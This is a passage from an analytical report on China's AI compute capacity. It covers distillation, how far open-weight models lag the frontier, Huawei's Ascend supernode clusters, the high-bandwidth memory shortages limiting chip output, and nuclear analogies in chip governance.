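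Distillation, like the low-enriched uranium that Iraq wanted for its separators, relies on work already done by a supplier who may refuse to help. A lab also cannot distil a model before the leader has built it, so the method is better for following closely than for overtaking.

Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 did better than earlier open models on offensive cyber tasks but much worse than the leading American ones, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If American models refuse to help with such tasks, their outputs contain less for a distilled model to learn from.

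Efficiency can also help a follower more than the leader if it saves what the follower lacks most. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity as one of the limits on serving long texts. At V3's 70 kilobytes per token, the cache for a million tokens would take up 70 GB, more than half the memory of an Ascend 910C. At 890 bytes, it takes up less than 1 GB, so a company short of memory can serve many more users with the same chips. American companies can adopt the same compression, but it helps them less if they already have more memory. The cache also takes up memory mainly when people use a model, so shrinking it does little to reduce the arithmetic needed to train a better one.

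### How far behind are open models?

Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which their developers keep private. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing China with the United States, but Chinese companies have made many of the best open models, including DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM series. An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same level.

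Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has newer results.

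| Measure | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general capability index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test of visual reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, for GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The larger figures from the autumn don't show that the lag has grown, because each row uses different tests. DeepSeek's own assessment is similar. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro's reasoning was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier.

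Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public tests understated how far open models lag by almost half. However, the private tests can underrate open models, because testers often run them through outside companies that may serve them badly.

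A lag of a few months can also mean a considerable difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after that model's release. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

None of these lags measures how much computation the Chinese labs have. By the Rosetta Stone formula, a lab four months behind would have about a third of the leader's computation, and one with a twenty-fifth would be about a year behind. Distillation, benchmarks that overstate the Chinese models' abilities, and timing could each account for part of the difference. A closed lab may finish a model months before releasing it, and a Chinese model may have been trained on foreign chips bought before the controls tightened.

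Labs also divide their computation between training, experiments and serving customers. A lab with few chips can use a large share of them to train one model and still come close to the frontier. The shortage would then limit how many experiments the lab can run and how many people can use the model, neither of which benchmark scores measure.

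## 2025–2026: larger clusters of weaker chips

A lab with weak chips can also use more of them, and Huawei has built its strategy on this. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2025 that only large systems of linked chips could keep supplying Chinese AI with enough computing power, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套*. Huawei calls these systems supernodes or SuperPoDs.

### Why chips do not simply add up

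Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on a single H800 would have taken about 300 years, so labs divide such work among thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful arithmetic. A cluster's utilisation is the share of its rated arithmetic that goes into training.

Labs combine several ways of dividing the work. They can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to learn from, then merge the groups' corrections after each step. They can also put successive layers of the model on different chips, each passing its results to the next. These methods send only modest traffic between servers, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow.

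Two other methods need much more communication between chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must combine their partial results before continuing. In expert parallelism, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, different chips hold different experts and pass tokens back and forth. These exchanges are so frequent that many operators keep them inside one server.

A scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by a system's fastest network, which lets them work almost as one machine. Communication outside the domain is much slower. In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack, but only 100 to chips in other racks. A lab with weaker chips has to spread the same work over more of them, so it needs a larger scale-up domain, or more of its heavy traffic will go over the slow links.

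Large clusters also break down often. 陶 (2026) recounts in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, on about 16,000 chips, stopped 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. After a failure, engineers usually have to bypass the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. 陶 blames the way such clusters link their servers, but a faster network does not stop chips from failing.

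### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei introduced its CloudMatrix 384 system in 2025. It joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose processors in 16 racks, 12 for computing and 4 for the network. Each server holds eight AI chips and seven switch chips, and a second layer of switches connects the 48 servers. The network is non-blocking, so all the chips can send data at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server.

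Each switch chip in the second layer has 48 ports and uses one for each server, so this design can connect at most 384 chips. To connect more, Huawei would have to use switches with more ports, add another layer of switches, or accept slower communication between distant chips.

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) found that Huawei's system had almost twice the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, an earlier 72-chip rack. It also had more than 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but used 4.1 times as much power. In the table, the Nvidia system's arithmetic performance comes from TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* and the link speeds come from Epoch AI. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.

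| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Memory | 49 TB | about 14 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,230 TB/s | about 580 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power, relative to the NVL72 | 4.1 | 1 |

Huawei used more than five times as many chips as Nvidia to get 1.7 times the arithmetic performance. Its links are less than half as fast, but its chips are also slower. An Ascend 910C therefore has more link speed per petaflop, about 0.5 TB/s compared with 0.36 TB/s for the Nvidia chip.

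The system's size makes its network expensive. Nvidia can use copper cables inside a single rack, but fast electrical signals fade over longer distances, so Huawei connects its racks with optical fibre. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to convert signals between electricity and light. Nvidia announced a similar optical system of 256 chips in 2022, then decided not to produce it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia could use faster chips instead, an option Huawei did not have.

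The CloudMatrix is good evidence of Huawei's skill in building networks, and Chinese factories can supply most of the networking hardware. It is weaker evidence of what China can build without foreign chipmakers, because TSMC made most of the 910C's logic dies.

### The layers of the Atlas 950

In September 2025 Huawei (2025) announced what it called the world's most powerful SuperPoDs. One of them, the Atlas 950, would connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, 21 times as many as the CloudMatrix. Huawei could not make the network non-blocking at that size, so it arranged the chips in layers:

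1. Each cabinet connects 64 chips.
2. Sixteen cabinets form a pod of 1,024 chips.
3. Another layer of switches connects eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips.

Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that the full system would need 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets and would cover about 1,000 square metres.

The advertised bandwidth is 16.3 petabytes per second, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*. Divided by 8,192 chips, that comes to 2 terabytes per second each, or 1 terabyte in each direction. The total therefore seems to be the sum of what all the chips can send and receive. Epoch AI calls this injection bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can put data into the network. The data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

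If each of the 1,024 chips in one pod tries to send data to another pod at its full speed of 1 terabyte per second, but the switches between the pods can carry only a quarter of the total, each chip gets 0.25 terabytes per second, less than in the CloudMatrix. The real figure could be higher or lower. Huawei has not published the system's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between two halves of the network, so outsiders cannot tell how well a job spread over all 8,192 chips would run.

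Software can reduce the problem by assigning work that requires heavy communication to chips that are close together. Models with many experts may also suit the system, because spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and run, and many of the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that system size makes up for the weaker chips.

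### What Huawei has delivered

Huawei planned to start selling the Atlas 950 in the fourth quarter of 2026. The first machine it showed in public, at a Shanghai AI conference in July, was a single pod of 1,024 chips in 16 computing cabinets. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) gives the design's maximum as 8,192 chips.

The commercial version is also a single pod. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei would open a cloud service based on a 1,024-chip system on 30 September in China and on 30 November abroad. In September Huawei unveiled a successor with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, and 中評社's *華為發布新一代AI算力基礎設施* reports that the previous generation had a maximum of 1,024. Huawei had earlier planned to put 15,488 chips in the Atlas 960.

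None of the Ascend 950 systems reported in use by late November 2026 had 8,192 chips. A cluster of 950DTs, the version with faster memory, began operating that month in the southern port of Shantou. It cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that budget would buy only 7,500 chips, with nothing left for buildings or networking.

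The older system is much more widespread. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's statement that customers have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C. Mint reports that these went to more than 370 customers. If each system has 384 chips, the average customer has about 1,000 chips, equivalent by their specifications to about 830 H100s. A few customers may have far more, but the total doesn't indicate the largest model any one customer could train.

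Other Chinese companies are building larger clusters. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes a 100,000-card system that the computer maker Sugon displayed in July, and Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* reports that JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads plan one of the same size. Such a cluster can consist of many smaller scale-up domains connected by a slower network, so its chip count is not comparable to the 72 in Nvidia's rack.

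### Two cluster calculations

With 4-bit ratings of 13.5 petaflops for Nvidia's B300 and 2 for Huawei's 950DT, the number of 950DTs needed to match a rack of 72 B300s is:

72 × 13.5 ÷ 2 = 486

At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the 486 Huawei chips would cost about $9.7 million and the Nvidia chips $2.9 million. The Huawei chips would also fill almost eight Atlas cabinets, so much of the traffic that Nvidia keeps inside one rack would have to travel between cabinets.

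The result is very different for work limited by memory bandwidth. A B300 has twice the bandwidth of a 950DT, so 144 of Huawei's chips would match the rack's bandwidth at about the same price. This makes large Ascend systems more attractive for generating text than for training. The 4-bit comparison is also less relevant to training, which mostly uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

The second calculation concerns a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 135 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training needed. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, and the H100's 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations per second, the run takes:

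5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

DeepSeek's figures suggest that 40% utilisation is realistic on Nvidia chips. By those figures, V3's pre-training achieved about 39% of the H800s' 16-bit rating, although most of the arithmetic used faster 8-bit operations. The table shows the effect of lower utilisation, counting an Ascend 950 as half an H100, as Epoch AI does.

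| Utilisation | Days on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Ascend 950s needed to finish in 146 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 146 | 200,000 |
| 30% | 195 | 267,000 |
| 20% | 293 | 400,000 |
| 10% | 585 | 800,000 |

Low utilisation has the same effect as a shortage of chips. ServerNews relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. On paper, these equal 80,000 H100s and could complete the run in about six months at 40% utilisation, or a year at 20%.

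Larger clusters also fail more often. If chips failed as often as in Meta's run, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every 30 minutes, and one of 200,000 about every 15. If each stop wasted five minutes, the smaller cluster would lose a sixth of its time and the larger one a third. Labs can reduce these losses by keeping spare chips ready and saving their progress more often. But a lab that uses two weak chips in place of one strong one has twice as many failures, unless the weak chips are more reliable.

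### Huawei's software

An AI developer usually writes programs in a general framework such as PyTorch. Other software turns those programs into instructions for a particular chip, divides up memory and schedules communication. Nvidia's version is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, first released in 2018. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for running a finished model can change its speed more than tenfold on the same hardware.

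DeepSeek's experience suggests that moving existing programs to Ascend is harder than Zuo and colleagues describe. They write that CANN makes the move "almost friction-free", but DeepSeek struggled when it tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend. According to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

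CANN may improve as more people use it. Nvidia gained much of its advantage by working with leading labs that pushed its chips to their limits and exposed faults, and Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. Huawei made CANN fully open-source in 2025, and 凤凰网科技 reports that more than 3,500 developers now contribute to the project or use its community each month. Export controls may speed this up. ServerNews reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects a new ban on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips to hurt the industry at first but speed up work on domestic alternatives. Even so, Epoch AI finds that CANN remains years behind CUDA and that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

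### What Ascend chips have trained and run

Huawei has used Ascend chips to train its own Pangu models. The largest that Zuo and colleagues describe, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and uses 39 billion of them for each token. Parameter count alone doesn't measure the model's quality or how much of the chips' computing capacity the training used.

Huawei also says that the CloudMatrix 384 is the only Chinese supernode to have trained a state-of-the-art model. 李 (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*, repeats this without naming the model. Published details of a leading model that an outside lab trained entirely on Ascend would be better evidence. DeepSeek's failed R2 run is the clearest reported attempt by an outside lab, although it came before the Ascend 950 and later work on CANN.

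The evidence is stronger for inference, which means running finished models. Huawei's engineers ran DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix and measured 1,943 generated tokens per second per chip, compared with the average of 1,850 that DeepSeek reported on the H800. The CloudMatrix processed prompts at 6,688 tokens per second per chip, compared with 4,026 for DeepSeek's system, excluding text whose results were already stored. The engineers used 8-bit arithmetic and found accuracy similar to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

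The companies reported these results themselves, and the conditions differed. Huawei tested with texts of a fixed length, while DeepSeek's numbers are averages from its own deployment. The Ascend system slowed to 538 tokens per second per chip when the engineers required each new token within 15 milliseconds instead of 50. Still, the test supports Huawei's case for large scale-up domains. The engineers spread the model so widely that each die held only one expert, and the fast network kept communication from becoming the main bottleneck.

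Several projects from 2026 also concern inference. The Shantou cluster answers requests from foreign users. DeepSeek expected to cut the price of its Pro model substantially once Ascend 950 supernodes became available in volume, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. That suggests DeepSeek planned to run the model for customers on Huawei's chips, which it could do even if it had trained the model on Nvidia's.

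### The cost of electricity

The CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's rack to do 1.7 times the arithmetic, or about 2.5 times as much power per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the last figure as 2.3 times.

Patel and colleagues argue that this matters little because China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity. They estimate that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. This makes it easier to find a suitable site for a data centre, though it does not guarantee that a particular data centre can get a large enough connection.

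A rough calculation supports their view. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts and would use about 246 gigawatt-hours during the 146-day run. If Ascend chips needed 2.5 times as much electricity, they would use about 370 gigawatt-hours more. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $37 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the 200,000 Ascend 950s needed for the same run, which would be about $4 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price.

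The calculation leaves out cooling and networking, which would raise the electricity bill. Lower utilisation would also raise it, because the chips would have to run for longer. But the penalty of 2.5 comes from a comparison with Blackwell, which is more efficient than the H100, so applying it to the H100 overstates the difference. None of these adjustments is likely to make electricity more than a small part of the total cost.

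Huawei is also trying to reduce the power its networks use. In the 4,096-chip Ascend 960 system, it has moved the optical components closer to the chips. According to TechNode, Huawei says 5,500 of the new units replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

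## 2026: memory limits how many chips can be made

A large cluster can make up for weak chips only if its builder can get enough of them. In 2026 Huawei's AI chip output depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC can make logic dies without EUV, but most AI chips also need HBM, and Chinese companies have so far made very little of it.

### Why AI chips need fast memory

A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory before it can do arithmetic with them. If a parameter takes up one byte, using it for one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but can read only 4 trillion bytes. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to use each parameter for many tokens every time it reads it:

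1,000 ÷ 4 ÷ 2 = 125 tokens

This is easy during prefill, when the system processes a user's prompt, because the chip can work on thousands of tokens together. During decode, when the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time for each user. The chip would have to serve at least 125 users at once to stay busy, and each user's key-value cache also takes up memory and bandwidth. In a model with many experts, each expert handles only some of the tokens, so the chip needs even more users.

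### Why HBM is hard to make

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM. The manufacturer makes copper-filled holes through each one, grinds the wafers down to about 50 micrometres and joins 8 or 12 dies into a stack. The thin dies can crack or warp, the joints can fail, and heat can build up in the stack.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated the losses at ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. For eight-die stacks of HBM3, a generation that SK Hynix has already moved beyond, they assumed yields of 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking and packaging, which multiply to about 25% overall. If each die contributed equally to the stacking losses, a stack of 12 would succeed 59% of the time, compared with 70% for a stack of eight.

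SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron supply almost all of the world's HBM. CXMT can make good ordinary DRAM without EUV, partly through quadruple patterning, but it has had little commercial reason to switch to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives CXMT more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, at a higher profit margin. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing in July 2026 included no HBM project. Wang and colleagues still expect the Chinese government to push the company to make more HBM.

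### The control and the stock

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on selling HBM to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the controls covered anything more advanced than HBM2E, the generation before HBM3. Wang and colleagues write that the controls covered HBM2E as well. Most of Huawei's stock was HBM2E, and the rush to buy it before the deadline is easier to explain if the controls covered it.

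Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Patel and colleagues estimate that China got 13 million stacks in total, including those from other sources. The Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of 16 GB each, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Huawei also had a stock of logic dies, having obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC. In their earlier CloudMatrix study, Patel and colleagues calculated that this was enough for 800,000 of the single-die Ascend 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. These dies gave SMIC time to expand. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of the year, leaving HBM as the main constraint. Chinese negotiators seem to have thought so too. In trade talks, they asked Washington to relax its HBM controls, but not to restore access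 to TSMC or lithography tools.

Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but it depended on foreign memory and logic dies that it could not simply reorder, so this output is not evidence of a working domestic route. Iraq had also looked abroad, for low-enriched uranium to feed its separators, but never got any. Huawei did obtain a large supply of foreign parts, though it would eventually run out.

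Epoch AI estimated how much HBM was left at the start of 2026:

1. The 13 million stacks held 208 million GB. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this, or about 166 million GB, went to Huawei.
2. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 included about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each, for a total of 97 million GB.
3. If 80% of packages worked, Huawei used about 122 million GB to make those chips.
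4. The remaining 45 million GB would support another 280,000 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 more 910Cs because HBM smuggled into China in 2025 left more of the old stock for 2026.

### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. In the last column of the table, a 910C counts as 0.8 of an H100 and either version of the 950 counts as 0.5.

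| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese company XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

Only about 14% of this computing power comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Chips with foreign HBM provide about 44%, and the 950PR provides the rest.

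Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips but provide less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei would provide only 6% as much as Nvidia.

Some rows are much better supported than others. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR comes from a news report about Huawei's plans. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but the match does not confirm where the memory comes from.

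### Huawei's substitute for HBM

Huawei uses the same logic in both versions of the Ascend 950 but gives them different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB, as much as the 910C, but its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's and 40% of the 950DT's. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) described the 950PR as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT as a chip for decoding and training.

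By the calculation above, the 950PR has to use each parameter for about 310 tokens per read to keep its arithmetic units busy. A prompt of several thousand tokens can provide more than enough. When the chip writes an answer for a single user, however, memory bandwidth limits its speed. If it had to read 100 GB of parameters for each token, a 950PR could produce at most 16 tokens per second, and a 950DT at most 40.

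Epoch AI thinks the memory in Huawei's 950PR is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. When Huawei began mass-producing the chip in early 2026, CXMT was already making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. In what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory also sits too far from the logic dies to be ordinary HBM.

Huawei's Xu described the memory as "proprietary, low-cost HBM", and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that a card built on the 950PR carries 112 GB of HBM. Huawei designs its own memory, so it can use the name for something other companies would not call HBM. Epoch AI's explanation fits the low bandwidth better, though it leaves open that CXMT may have made a custom hybrid.

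CXMT's LPDDR is good enough for Huawei's best phones. Ahmad and Wagner took apart Kirin 9030 phones and found CXMT's LPDDR in some and Samsung memory in others. If the 950PR uses similar LPDDR, its memory is a better example of a domestic route than the 910C's, because CXMT can keep making it.

The 950PR cannot fully replace chips that use HBM. A company can use it to process prompts, but 950PRs used to generate answers will sit idle much of the time while data loads from memory. Nvidia sells a chip with similar 4-bit performance and bandwidth, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, but Nvidia can also make millions of chips with HBM. Huawei's published plans to 2029 do not include more chips with the 950PR's kind of memory, although a severe shortage could change those plans.

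### Higher and lower estimates for 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for all the dies SMIC could make.

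Their forecast for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips. The totals differ mainly because Epoch AI includes the 950PR and thinks the foreign stock lasted longer. Patel and colleagues considered low-power memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. That claim was too broad, since prefill is a large part of inference, but the memory's limitations are a good reason not to count a 950PR as equal to a chip with HBM.

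Another estimate falls between the two. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend series. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips.

The similar estimates for domestic HBM are not independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. Epoch AI treats these forecasts as rates reached at the end of each year and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. These two assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four. Without them, the estimate would rise to nearly a million 950DTs, which would still provide only about 2% of Nvidia's computing power.

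### CXMT's first HBM3E

Even 240,000 chips may be too many, judging by the latest reports. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. Since early 2024 XMC had been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month, but nobody had confirmed any production there. Huawei has delivered some 950DTs, including those in the Shantou cluster, but does not name the company that makes their memory.

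The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a faster successor to HBM3. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* described this as sending samples to Chinese chip designers, with limited production to follow within two months. Reuters' sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number that work.

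Wang and colleagues had assumed a similar yield for the older HBM3, so CXMT seems to have moved to the next generation without a drop in yield. But one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing, and would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had already raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive. CXMT can expect to sell its HBM despite the low yield because its customers have few alternatives.

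CXMT also relies on foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that it had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy advanced machines from Japan for making the vertical connections in HBM. It was not on the US Entity List at the time. A domestic supply of HBM would free Huawei from Samsung and SK Hynix, but foreign governments could still slow its growth by restricting the tools.

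### With Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the 950PR and all foreign memory. It breaks Nvidia's lead into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power that each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

compute gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
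| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Epoch AI expects the gap in HBM to narrow as CXMT improves its yields and increases the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei's output using domestic HBM would grow to almost 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e), but Nvidia's output would approach 100 million.

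Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte grows because its chips improve faster. For 2028, Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will perform 38 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with 256 GB of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 should perform 4 quadrillion with 288 GB, if it doubles the memory of the larger 950DT as planned. The Nvidia chip would then do almost 11 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. The table's figure of 9 is an average across each company's mix of chips.

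This part of the model is sensitive to how much memory Nvidia gives each chip, and reports for the Rubin Ultra range from 192 GB to 1 TB. With more memory per chip, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same supply, and its lead per gigabyte would shrink. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will get 44% of the world's HBM in 2028, and that Huawei will get 65% of CXMT's, down from 75% in 2026 as other Chinese designers compete for it. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges for these years, the compute gap remains more than 20-fold.

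Smuggling more memory would help Huawei but would not close its gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would need more than $40 billion of memory and would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### The 2030 scenario

Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation, for 2030, assumes that Chinese companies can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and devote 30% of them to HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times its estimated total for 2026 but only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

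Two million wafers a month is a generous assumption. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT could reach 500,000 a month by 2028. Epoch AI cites estimates of 1.4 million for all Chinese companies by the end of 2030. If Huawei's output fell in proportion, it would make about 8 to 13 million H100e.

The calculation also assumes that SMIC could supply enough logic dies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei would make only the Ascend 980 in 2030, with eight times the performance of the Ascend 950. Each chip would equal about four H100s, so 12 to 18 million H100e would take 3 to 4.5 million chips. If Huawei reached that performance mainly by adding silicon, each chip would need about 5,300 mm² of logic, twice the estimate for the Ascend 970.

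A standard wafer is about 70,700 mm². If 35% of the dies worked, as in the earlier example for a 400 mm² die, Huawei would need roughly 54,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, even without packaging losses. Patel and colleagues forecast 80,000 wafers a month for all of SMIC's advanced production in 2027, including phone chips and other companies' AI chips. Better designs and yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, and SMIC and Huawei's own factories will probably expand by 2030. But if China solved its HBM shortage on this scale, Huawei could again be short of logic dies, which SMIC makes on lithography machines that come mostly from ASML.

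## What the Iraqi case can and cannot show about chips

Writers on AI policy often compare chips with nuclear material, usually to argue for or against treaties and inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Its examples include the wartime bomb project, early plans for international control and the IAEA, but not Iraq's separators. Hatz argues that the comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

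### Is a chip like uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) urges governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks and colleagues point out that both are hard to make, and that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a non-proliferation treaty for chips that would build on existing controls over chokepoints such as EUV machines. Under the treaty, countries that accepted safeguards and tracked their chips could buy them in large numbers.

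*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) also compares chips with uranium but notes a flaw in the comparison. Chips are the machines that process data to train a model, so a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. This makes smuggling more valuable, because a smuggled chip can work for years, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium.

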